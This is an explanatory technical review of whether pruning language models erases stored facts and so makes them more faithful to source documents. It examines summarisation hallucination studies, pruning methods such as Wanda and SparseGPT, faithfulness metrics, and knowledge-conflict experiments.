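# Does removing parametric knowledge make language models rely more on their source? Evidence from compression and its implications for faithfulness

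## What does it mean for a model to rely on its memory or on its source?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and on the text it is working from. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The text includes the instruction, any document that comes with it, and the words generated so far. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract or a news report wants the contents of that document, but the weights can lead the model to write something that isn't in it.

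Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*. A news article about a family trip to a safari park in northern California begins with the words "Bolton-born boxer Amir Khan", but the model's summary introduces him as "a 28-year-old boxer born in Boston". Bolton is a town in the north-west of England.

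The example does not show why the model produced "Boston". Training may have left it with a false association between Khan and Boston that overrode the article. But the model could also have slipped from one name to the other with nothing in its weights about Khan, because Boston is a much more common word than Bolton, the two look alike, and the story takes place in America. A simple check would be to ask the same model, without the article, where Khan was born. If it answers "Bolton", a false memory is not the explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that it answers "Boston".

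### Memory, source and truth

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, distinguish parametric knowledge, which a model learned in training and holds in its weights (also called parameters), from contextual knowledge, which is the information in the text the model receives when someone uses it. The source is the document to be summarised or the passage that should answer a question. "Memory" is shorthand here for parametric knowledge and doesn't imply any resemblance to human memory. A knowledge conflict occurs when parametric and contextual knowledge disagree, as in the hypothetical Boston case. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the term "intra-memory conflict" for facts on which the training data was contradictory, so the weights may not hold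 a single clear answer for the source to contradict.

Faithfulness is an output's agreement with the source, and factuality is its truth about the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopts this distinction for the whole field of text generation. A summary that calls Khan Bolton-born is both faithful and factual, while one that calls him Boston-born is neither. If the newspaper had misprinted "Boston-born" in the article itself, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false. If the article left out Khan's Olympic career and the summary added that he won a silver medal in 2004, the addition would be true but unfaithful, because nothing in the article would support it.

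In summarization, a hallucination is output that the source does not support, so the true sentence about the medal counts as one. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that the same rule applies in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A correct statement still counts as hallucinated there if the supplied text does not back it up. However, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that background knowledge is welcome in a summary if it is true and makes the summary better. On their view, a model that stopped mentioning the medal would write a worse summary, even though its hallucination score had improved.

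### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Hallucinations are either intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "born in Boston" does. An extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor rules out, such as the Olympic medal.

That is Ji and colleagues' wording, and it is the easiest to apply. Maynez and colleagues draw the distinction slightly differently, by where the hallucinated material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one summary they examined called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article had presented him only as a likely candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document. Examples are the name "Nigel Goldsmith" in a summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith, and the year 2016, which was correct but did not appear in that article.

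The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on the boxer example. Ji and colleagues would call "Boston" intrinsic because it contradicts "Bolton". If "Boston" appears nowhere in the article, Maynez and colleagues would call it extrinsic, like "Nigel". Their older definition, which depends on where the content came from, is more useful for studying memory, because a name that is absent from the document must come at least partly from the weights, whether from a stored fact or just a habit of writing common words.

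*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) changes the meaning of "extrinsic" again, using it for output that is inconsistent with the training data. This definition can apply even to answers to questions that come with no document. Figures for "extrinsic hallucination" from 2020 and 2025 may therefore measure different things.

### Where a transformer holds facts and how it reads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two kinds of component, attention heads and a feed-forward layer, which compute adjustments and add them to the vectors.

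Attention heads carry information between token positions. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains for non-specialists that a head computes three vectors for every token: a query (what information is relevant to the token), a key (what information the token can provide) and a value (the information itself). The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value the head copies to the first. When the model is choosing the word after "born in", a head can match that position with the opening of the article and copy information from "Bolton". Every other operation in a standard transformer works on each position separately, which *Sightline* (2026) uses as the basis of a method for tracing data through models. Anything the article contributes to the summary must therefore pass through attention.

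The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. A common description, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, take from earlier interpretability research, treats it as a memory made of keys and values:

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where aⱼ = σ(x · kⱼ)

Here x is the vector at the current position, each kⱼ is a pattern that training has fixed, and σ is a simple non-linear function. When x resembles a pattern, its coefficient aⱼ is large, and the layer adds a large amount of the matching vector vⱼ. If some combination of patterns responds to "this boxer, birthplace wanted", the vectors it adds can raise the probability of "Boston" with no article in sight. (These keys and values are fixed weights. An attention head computes its keys and values afresh from the text.)

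As a first approximation, feed-forward layers store facts and attention heads draw information from the source. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says that feed-forward layers "often" retrieve facts, while attention mainly routes information. Augenstein is more doubtful that feed-forward neurons are the main store of knowledge, and suggests that attention weights encode knowledge too. Where knowledge is stored matters for compression, because a method that removes weights from both kinds of component may damage the model's memory along with its ability to use the source.

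### Pruning and quantisation

Large models are expensive to store and run. Pruning is one way to shrink them, by setting some of a trained model's weights to zero or deleting whole components. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 50% sparsity half the weights are zero. Unstructured pruning can remove weights anywhere in the model. Semi-structured pruning follows a fixed pattern, such as two zeros in every block of four weights. This pattern suits the hardware but sometimes removes a weight that unstructured pruning would have kept. Structured pruning removes whole components.

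Pruning methods usually give each weight a score and remove the weights with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the weight's absolute size. Newer methods also use the weight's inputs when the model processes a small sample of ordinary text, in order to change each layer's output as little as possible. These scores don't take into account whether a weight helps to store a birthplace or to copy a name. If pruning removes facts in particular, it does so as a side effect, which has to be shown with evidence.

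Quantisation keeps every weight in a model but stores each one with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32 or 16. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so 4-bit quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If compression makes a model more faithful by removing facts, quantisation should help only to the extent that this rounding also removes facts.

### How to test which one a model is using

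You can seldom tell from the output alone where a fact came from. If the summary had read "born in Bolton", the town could have come from the article or from the weights. To find out, researchers control what the model receives. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) use three types of question in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. The table shows these questions for a model that has learned Khan's birthplace correctly.

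| Question type | Text that comes with "Where was Amir Khan born?" | Correct answer | Where that answer can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | Bolton | Memory |
| Open-book | The article ("Bolton-born") | Bolton | Memory or source |
| Overriding | The article, altered to read "Leeds-born" | Leeds | Source |

The open-book question is the natural test of whether a model reads its source, but it gives the weakest evidence because, as Jin and colleagues point out, a model can ignore the passage and still answer correctly. The overriding question avoids this problem by using a passage that contradicts the model's memory. Longpre and colleagues create such passages by swapping names. In one passage on the First World War, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany, and a model that still answers "Germany" has relied on its memory. They count only questions that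 the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, so that they don't mistake an inability to do the task for reliance on memory.

A drawback of altered passages is that they are false and sometimes absurd. Huang and colleagues instead look for conflicts that arise without tampering. They ask the model a question many times without a source, keep an answer if it appears in at least half of the attempts, and then select the cases where a genuine passage contradicts it. In these cases the source is right and the model's memory is wrong, as in the hypothetical Boston case. *MemoReason* (2026), a newer benchmark, replaces familiar names throughout a document but keeps its structure, the question and the reasoning steps the same, so that a change in performance points to the familiarity of the names as the cause.

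If pruning has erased "Bolton" from a model's weights, an article that reads "Leeds-born" no longer overrides anything, and the question only tests reading comprehension. The model may then follow the source more often simply because it has no conflicting memory. This would be expected if lost facts are the cause, but detecting it requires a closed-book score alongside the overriding score.

The usual summary figure for overriding questions is the memorisation ratio:

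MR = MemR / (MemR + ConR)

MemR is the share of answers that match the model's memory, and ConR is the share that match the source. The ratio is MemR / (MemR + ConR), so it is 0 when all the answers it counts match the source and 1 when they all match memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 overriding questions. Before pruning, it gives the remembered answer 30 times, the source's answer 60 times and something else 10 times, so its ratio is 30/90, or 0.33. After pruning, the counts are 10, 40 and 50, and the ratio is 10/50, or 0.20. By this measure, the pruned model relies less on memory, but it also gives the source's answer less often, and half its answers match neither. The ratio leaves those answers out, so a drop in it is hard to interpret without ConR.

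### The hypothesis, link by link

Chrysostomou and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in the summaries of pruned models. They suggested that this happens because losing parametric knowledge "forces" a model to rely more on the source document. This explanation combines four claims, any one of which could be false even if the other three are true.

1. **Pruning erases facts.** In the running example, the pruned model should no longer answer "Boston" when there is no article. It might still do so, if the missing weights were spare ones or if a weakened association is strong enough to surface.

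2. **The ability to read the source survives.** Pruning might equally damage the attention heads that bring "Bolton" forward from the article. A model with neither the memory nor the means of reading would have to put some other town in the gap.

3. **The model then leans more on the source.** This looks automatic once the facts have gone and the reading is intact, but it isn't. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so whatever share "Boston" loses must go somewhere. It may go to "Bolton". It may also go to "London", a safe guess for a British boxer, or to a wording that leaves the birthplace out.

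4. **Hallucination falls because of that.** Pruned models might lose facts, read well and follow the source more closely, and still owe their better scores to something else. A model that has become worse at rephrasing may copy whole sentences from the article, and a copied sentence is almost bound to be faithful, whatever the weights contain about Amir Khan. Lexical overlap, the extent to which a summary shares words and word sequences with its source, would rise in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to remove facts without making the model a worse writer, or make it a worse writer without removing facts.

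## What did the study of pruned summarisers find?

The hypothesis began as an explanation for one result. Chrysostomou and colleagues had language models summarise the same documents before and after pruning, and the pruned models' summaries scored better on nearly every automatic measure of faithfulness. They first posted the study in November 2023 and published the final version in September 2024. The models they tested date from 2022 and 2023 and are now several generations old, but the same group returned to the question with newer models in 2026.

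### Models, documents and prompts

Chrysostomou and colleagues pruned seven models trained to follow instructions: Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B (B means billions of weights), Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B, and OPT-IML 1.3B and 30B. They pruned each model with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and with two newer methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. Each method was used in two patterns that remove half the weights, 50% unstructured sparsity and the semi-structured 2:4 pattern (two zeros in every block of four). They removed no more than half because language modelling breaks down soon after that point.

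The researchers then used perplexity to check how well each pruned model still predicted ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Magnitude pruning in the 2:4 pattern raised the perplexity of OPT-IML 30B from 10.56 to 246.42. Falcon 7B's perplexity rose from 19.93 to 52.11 with SparseGPT and to 85.68 with Wanda. Because of such results, they excluded magnitude pruning, Falcon 7B and OPT-IML 1.3B from the rest of the study.

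Some of the pruned models that the study dropped had not collapsed. With SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, the perplexity of OPT-IML 1.3B rose by 70%, while that of Llama-2 7B, which the study kept, rose by 66%. Magnitude pruning at 50% raised the perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 4.30 to only 5.61, not far from SparseGPT's 5.18. Summaries from that magnitude-pruned model would have helped to show whether the effect depends on careful selection of the weights to remove.

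The five remaining models summarised 1,183 documents from five datasets. Three (FactCC, Polytope and SummEval) consist of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, 1,045 in all. The other two contain 85 excerpts from terms of service and 53 abstracts of clinical trials. Each model received three differently worded requests for a short summary of every document, and the group averaged the scores. The models always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling at random.

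### How Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights

For the sample of text that both methods need, the study used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages.

Wanda is the simpler method. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiply the size of each weight by the size of the input it acts on:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the norm of input j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values across all tokens in the sample. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output and removes those with the lowest scores. In this invented example, one output has four weights, and Wanda removes two of them.

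| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Norm of its input | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wanda score | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Magnitude pruning | Keeps | Removes | Keeps | Removes |
| Wanda | Keeps | Keeps | Removes | Removes |

Magnitude pruning removes weight 2 because it is small, even though its large input gives it more influence on the output than any other weight. This matters in practice because large language models have a few inputs about 100 times larger than the rest, and their predictions get much worse without those inputs.

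The example also shows why the 2:4 pattern does more damage than unstructured pruning. Suppose the next four weights for the same output all score below 0.2. Unstructured pruning at 50% can remove those four and keep everything in the table. The 2:4 pattern has to remove two weights from each block of four, so it removes weights 3 and 4 and keeps two less important weights from the next block. When Sun and colleagues applied Wanda to Llama-2 7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2% with unstructured pruning and to 48.8% with the 2:4 pattern.

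SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, score each weight by the error that would be left after the best possible adjustment:

ε = w² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ, where H = XXᵀ + λI

The matrix H records how the layer's inputs vary together, m is the position of the weight w, and λ is a small constant that makes H invertible. Suppose two inputs are always equal and have weights 2 and 3, so that together they contribute 5 times the input. If SparseGPT deletes the first weight and raises the second to 5, the output doesn't change, even though the deleted weight was fairly large. SparseGPT works through a layer column by column, correcting later weights as it goes.

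Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score becomes the square of Wanda's if one sets λ to zero and ignores the relationships between inputs. The study's two methods are therefore closely related, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both remain in use. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which covers the compression of a Polish language model, describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT, and *Wanda++* (2025) refines Wanda with gradient information.

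Wanda's formula gives one reason to expect pruning to remove facts. In the key-and-value picture of a feed-forward layer, a pattern that responded only to Amir Khan's birthplace would rarely be active in 128 passages of web text. Its coefficient would therefore have a small norm, and the weights attached to it would be among the first that Wanda removed. Patterns that help to copy names would be active in almost any passage, so Wanda would be more likely to keep their weights. This is only a plausible argument, though, because a real model may spread a fact over many patterns that it also uses for other things.

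### How the study scored hallucination

The study used two automatic measures, one of which has two variants. SummaC (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) relies on an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one piece of text implies another. Entailment models can make mistakes on long texts. In one of Laban and colleagues' examples, the model gave a probability of 0.91 that a whole document implied a whole summary, even though nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

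SummaC therefore compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. The simpler variant, SummaC-ZS, takes the best match score for each summary sentence and averages them. In the same example, the best scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. SummaC-Conv instead uses the full distribution of match scores for each summary sentence, with weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples, so that a single outlier has less effect. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% in telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, where guessing would give 50%.

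If the summary in the example left out its third sentence, its SummaC-ZS score would rise from 0.67 to 0.985. A model can therefore improve its score by summarising the source more accurately or by including less in the summary.

*HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate summarization model as a judge. For each token of a finished summary, the judge calculates the token's probability with the article (p) and without it (q).

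HaRiM = average of (1 − p)(1 − (p − q))

HaRiM+ = average of log p − 7 × HaRiM

Suppose, with invented numbers for the boxer example, that the judge gives "Bolton" a probability of 0.9 with the article and 0.1 without it. The token adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the HaRiM sum. If the judge gives "Boston" a probability of 0.05 with the article and 0.3 without it, that token adds 0.95 × 1.25 = 1.19. Because both probabilities come from the judge, they can't show whether the pruned model itself took "Boston" from its weights.

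Son and colleagues compared their scores with human judgements of factuality using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.42 for CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.14 for summaries of BBC articles. They also found that the judge gives higher scores to text like its own. In one example, its own summary scored 3.70 and a human-written one scored 1.72. Inserting a "not" that made the human summary false lowered its score only to 1.53, so style can affect HaRiM+ far more than factual accuracy does. Both groups tested their measures on news summaries, so it is unclear how well the scores work for contracts and clinical trials.

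Chrysostomou and colleagues turned each score into a hallucination risk ratio:

risk ratio = original model's score / pruned model's score

All the scores rise as summaries become more faithful, so a ratio below 1 favours the pruned model. A ratio of 0.5 means that the score doubled, not that the number of hallucinations halved, although Chrysostomou and colleagues describe a ratio of 0.49 as roughly halving the risk.

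*Lighter, yet More Faithful* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, gives the raw scores, which show how misleading the ratio can be. On the FactCC articles, SparseGPT raised Llama-2 7B's SummaC-ZS score from 0.26 to 0.35, a ratio of 0.74. If we treat the rest of the scale as the unsupported part, that part shrank by 12%, from 0.74 to 0.65. Falcon 7B, which was still in the study at that stage, improved from 0.60 to 0.73. Its gain was larger than Llama-2's (0.13 against 0.09), but its ratio of 0.82 makes the gain look smaller.

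Another problem with HaRiM+ ratios is that they show which model did better, but not by how much. Neither term in the formula can be greater than zero, yet the scores in both papers are positive, so the software presumably adds a constant or uses a variant of the formula. Adding a constant changes the ratio. In the same FactCC test, Llama-2 7B went from 3.44 to 3.56, a ratio of 0.97. Subtracting three from both scores would give 0.44 and 0.56, a ratio of 0.79.

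### What the risk ratios show

The final study made 300 comparisons, covering every combination of five models, five datasets, two pruning methods, two patterns and three scores. In 284 of them the pruned model did significantly better, meaning that a difference of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance. The only ratio above 1 was 1.01, for Llama-2 7B on the terms of service. The table below shows the ratios averaged over the five datasets, with SparseGPT first and Wanda second in each cell.

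| Model | HaRiM+, 2:4 | HaRiM+, 50% | SummaC-Conv, 2:4 | SummaC-Conv, 50% | SummaC-ZS, 2:4 | SummaC-ZS, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.73 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
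| Mistral 7B | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.89 |

Chance can't explain a pattern this consistent, but there are fewer than 284 independent pieces of evidence. The same documents recur throughout, the pruning methods are similar, and the two SummaC variants correlate at 0.82. HaRiM+ correlates with them only moderately, at 0.45 and 0.53. The averages also give the 53 trial abstracts as much weight as the 634 Polytope articles.

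The SummaC ratios are lower for the 2:4 pattern than for unstructured pruning in every model. Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that the 2:4 pattern removes more of the important weights, probably including some that hold knowledge. The gains also tend to be larger in models where pruning did more harm to language modelling. SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern raised perplexity by 66% in Llama-2 7B, which had a SummaC-ZS ratio of 0.67, and by 10% in OPT-IML 30B, which had a ratio of 0.85.

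That would fit a loss of facts and a loss of writing ability equally well. It also doesn't fully explain the results, because unstructured pruning raised the perplexity of OPT-IML 30B by less than 2%, yet its SummaC ratios were still about 0.9.

The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. For Llama-2 7B on FactCC, with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, the SummaC-ZS ratio is 0.74 when calculated from the first version's scores, but the final version reports 0.47. The first version capped each summary at a quarter of its source's length, while the final version let the models continue until they stopped by themselves or reached their maximum length. This change may explain part of the difference.

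Chrysostomou and colleagues also checked whether pruning had made the summaries worse in other ways, by comparing them with reference summaries. They used ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. In 100 comparisons per method, summaries from models pruned with SparseGPT scored significantly higher than the original model's in 19 and lower in 11, while those from models pruned with Wanda scored higher in 20 and lower in 26. They concluded that the pruned and original models' summaries were broadly comparable in quality.

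One exception raises doubts about the risk scores. When Wanda pruned OPT-IML 30B in the 2:4 pattern, the model's BERTScore on the clinical trials fell from 83.12 to 70.64, the lowest of any model on any dataset. Many of those summaries were probably faulty, yet all three risk ratios still favoured the pruned model, with a SummaC-ZS ratio of 0.77.

### What human readers found

Automatic scores this imperfect need human checks. Chrysostomou and colleagues chose Llama-2 7B as the model that pruning had helped most and Mistral 7B as the one it had helped least, although OPT-IML 30B had gained less than Mistral on the SummaC averages. For each model, they took 100 news articles and paired the original model's summary with one from the version that SparseGPT had pruned in the 2:4 pattern. Two readers compared the summaries without knowing which was which, and a third settled disagreements.

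The readers compared pairs of summaries on questions such as which contained more hallucinations, and many pairs had no winner. The table gives the number of articles on which they chose each summary. The p-values come from a sign test on those counts, excluding the undecided pairs. Each p-value is the probability that tossing a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven.

| Which summary... | Llama-2 7B: original | Llama-2 7B: pruned | p | Mistral 7B: original | Mistral 7B: pruned | p |
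|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinates more? | 31 | 14 | 0.02 | 12 | 10 | 0.8 |
| omits more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 0.01 | 9 | 13 | 0.5 |
| repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0.004 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 |
| aligns better with the article? | 28 | 21 | 0.4 | 31 | 23 | 0.3 |

Chrysostomou and colleagues describe the first row as the number of summaries that contain hallucinations, but they asked which summary in each pair had more. In an undecided pair, both summaries might have had none, or the same amount. We therefore can't calculate a hallucination rate for either model from these counts.

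For Llama-2 7B, the readers' judgements support the automatic scores. For Mistral 7B, a split of 12 to 10 is no evidence of a difference, even though its SummaC-ZS ratio on the same three news datasets was between 0.76 and 0.79. Either the true effect was too small to detect with 100 articles, or the automatic scores measured something that readers don't count as faithfulness.

The Llama-2 result may also be less solid than its p-value suggests. In an intermediate draft, Chrysostomou and colleagues reported the same comparison with 50 articles. For Llama-2 7B, readers found more hallucinations in the original model's summary for 21 articles and in the pruned model's for 5. For Mistral, the count was 5 each. They don't say whether the later 100 articles include those 50. If they do, the original Llama-2 7B hallucinated more on 10 of the additional 50 articles and the pruned model on 9, so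 nearly all of the pruned model's advantage came from the first 50.

The evidence that pruned Llama-2 7B leaves out more information is at least as strong as the evidence that it hallucinates less. The two results may be connected, because a summary that contains less information has less room for error. Readers also preferred the original models' summaries for overall alignment with the article, although those differences could easily be due to chance.

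At least one of the pruned models' remaining mistakes does not appear to come from a stored fact. An article described how a woman working as a model on the game show *The Price Is Right* accidentally revealed the right answer to a contestant, but a pruned model's summary said the contestant revealed it. The summary used people and events from the article but mixed up who did what. Erasing facts wouldn't prevent that kind of error, and any damage to the language model's reading ability could make it more common.

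### How the explanation changed

The first version of the paper made a stronger claim about the cause than the published one. In the first abstract, Chrysostomou and colleagues wrote that their analysis suggested pruned models depend more on the source and "less on their parametric knowledge from pre-training". The published abstract includes only the claim about the source. The title also changed, from one beginning "Lighter, yet More Faithful" to one that only names the subject.

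In the body of the final paper, Chrysostomou and colleagues still offer lost knowledge as a hypothesis, and they support it with the finding that summaries share more wording with their sources as sparsity rises. Their conclusion mentions only this overlap as a possible explanation for the lower hallucination risk scores. They did not ask the pruned models closed-book questions in either version of the paper, although doing so could have shown whether the models had lost any facts. Instead, they relied on earlier work by Namburi and colleagues on compression and stored knowledge.

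## Does pruning erase facts but spare the ability to read a source?

Chrysostomou and colleagues relied on an earlier study, *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023), which tested how different compression methods affect stored facts in several families of models. Its main criticism was that perplexity and general benchmarks are too coarse to reveal these effects. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) addressed the same problem with a benchmark that has separate tasks for knowledge learned in training and knowledge supplied in the prompt, but it had no questions in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned.

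Jin and colleagues included them, and their experiments are the most direct test of whether pruning removes facts but leaves a model able to read a source.

### How much pruning each type of question tolerates

Jin and colleagues pruned OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B with SparseGPT, at sparsity levels ten percentage points apart. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly. For each set of questions, they then found the highest sparsity at which the four models' average accuracy stayed within a relative 5% of its original value, so an average of 60% could fall to 57%.

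| Question type | Dataset | Number of questions | Highest tolerable sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 7,993 | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 2,032 | 40% |
| Open-book | TriviaQA (only passages short enough for the models) | 881 | 50% |
| Open-book | NaturalQuestions | 7,700 | 60% |
| Overriding | DisentQA (NaturalQuestions with altered passages) | 7,700 | 70% |

Removing 30% of LLaMA-13B's weights raised its perplexity only from 6.6 to 6.8. A model can therefore be close to losing a noticeable share of its facts while still predicting ordinary text almost as well as before.

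At the 50% sparsity used in the summarisation study, closed-book accuracy had dropped by more than 5% on both datasets, while open-book accuracy on TriviaQA was at that limit. This roughly fits the hypothesis, but the gap was smaller in two further experiments. When Jin and colleagues used Wanda instead of SparseGPT, the tolerable sparsity on TriviaQA was 30% for closed-book questions and 40% for open-book ones. For two versions of another model, Pythia-12B, the figures were 20% and 30%. Both gaps are a single step on their sparsity scale. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, the models had lost some facts and some of their ability to answer from a passage, and the more damaging 2:4 pattern would probably have reduced both further.

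Pruning sometimes improved accuracy, by 9.7% for OPT-30B on overriding questions and by 3.5% for LLaMA-13B on open-book NaturalQuestions. The OPT-30B result is consistent with a weaker memory interfering less with reading. However, Jin and colleagues report only how often the models gave the passage's answer, not how often they gave the remembered one. The original OPT-30B may have lost points by answering from memory, or by wording correct answers differently from the answer key. They also used all 7,700 questions, whether or not a model knew the original answers, so for many passages there may have been no remembered answer to override.

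In an appendix, Jin and colleagues looked more closely at such gains, using tasks in which a model has to infer a rule about lists of numbers from labelled examples. They compared the pruned models' answers with those the models would give without the examples. As accuracy rose, the two sets of answers tended to diverge, so the examples were having more influence. They suggest that pruning may strengthen the effect of the context, but say they haven't tested this. Lists of numbers also involve no stored facts, so lost knowledge could hardly explain the change.

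### Smaller models and separate layers

SparseGPT might happen to remove weights that matter for facts, in which case the results would reflect the pruning method more than the models. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared OPT models of different sizes, all trained from scratch on the same amount of text. Moving from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion cut closed-book accuracy by more than 5%. Moving to 6.7 billion, less than a quarter of the original size, cut open-book accuracy by no more than 5%.

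The comparison shows that recalling facts depends more on model size than reading a source does. It can't show that pruning erases facts, because the smaller models had learned fewer facts to begin with and had not lost any.

Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters a model needs to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts. Storing Amir Khan's birthplace doesn't help a model store another boxer's. But a mechanism that copies a name from a passage works for any boxer, so a small set of weights could be enough for every document. Jin and colleagues did not test this conjecture either.

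They tested where the two abilities are located by pruning only the feed-forward layers or only the attention layers of LLaMA-13B. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced closed-book accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. For learning a rule from examples, the two kinds of layer mattered about equally. This fits the description of feed-forward layers as a store of facts, but the comparison is uneven. LLaMA-13B has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so removing the same percentage of each removes about twice as many feed-forward weights.

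The experiment also included no questions about a passage, so it can't show which layers a model needs to read a document, or which layers determine its answer when its memory conflicts with the source.

### What the prompt demonstrated

Every question in these tests followed a worked example. In one open-book prompt, the example consists of a short passage defining a bothy as a small house in Scotland, a question about what a bothy is, and the answer "House". The model then receives the real passage and question. For overriding questions, the example's answer follows the passage instead of the facts from training, so the prompt demonstrates the behaviour the test measures.

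The 70% figure therefore shows that heavily pruned models can follow a source after seeing an example of how to do it, but not that they will do so without one. Chrysostomou and colleagues asked for a summary without demonstrating what to do when the document disagrees with the model's memory. The answers in Jin and colleagues' tests are also only a few words long, whereas a summariser has to choose what to include and keep track of who did what over several sentences, as in the story about the model on *The Price Is Right*.

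### Removing the weights behind memorised text

Pruning affects both memory and reading, so it can't show whether a model could lose one and keep the other. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya, et al., 2025) introduces a more selective edit.

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction, meaning a combination of small changes to many weights. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a guide to the paper, explains that the curvature for a single memorised passage is high because slightly changing the relevant weights ruins the recitation. The pattern reverses when the curvature is averaged over many passages.

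A weight direction that matters for only one memorised passage looks almost flat when the loss is averaged over many passages. In an invented example with 1,000 passages, a small move in such a direction raises the loss on the memorised passage by 10 and leaves the other 999 unchanged, so the average loss rises by only 0.01. A small move in a second direction disrupts a mechanism that every passage uses, such as copying names, and raises the loss on each passage by 0.5, so the average also rises by 0.5.

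Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical, because the number of pairs of weights is the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC for each weight matrix:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the vector that enters the matrix, and g measures how sensitive the loss is to each of the matrix's outputs. A and G describe which input patterns are common and which output patterns affect the loss. ⊗ pairs every output pattern with every input pattern, and each pair corresponds to one component of the weight matrix. That component's curvature is the product of the two patterns' strengths, λᵢμⱼ.

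The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest ones until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose two output patterns have strengths 4 and 1, and two input patterns have strengths 3 and 1. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first component alone accounts for 60%, so the edit removes the other three.

A is the same matrix as SparseGPT's H, apart from scaling and a small constant. Both methods therefore tend to protect weights that act on common input patterns, which makes the results relevant to pruning. However, the K-FAC edit also takes the outputs into account and removes combinations of weights instead of single ones.

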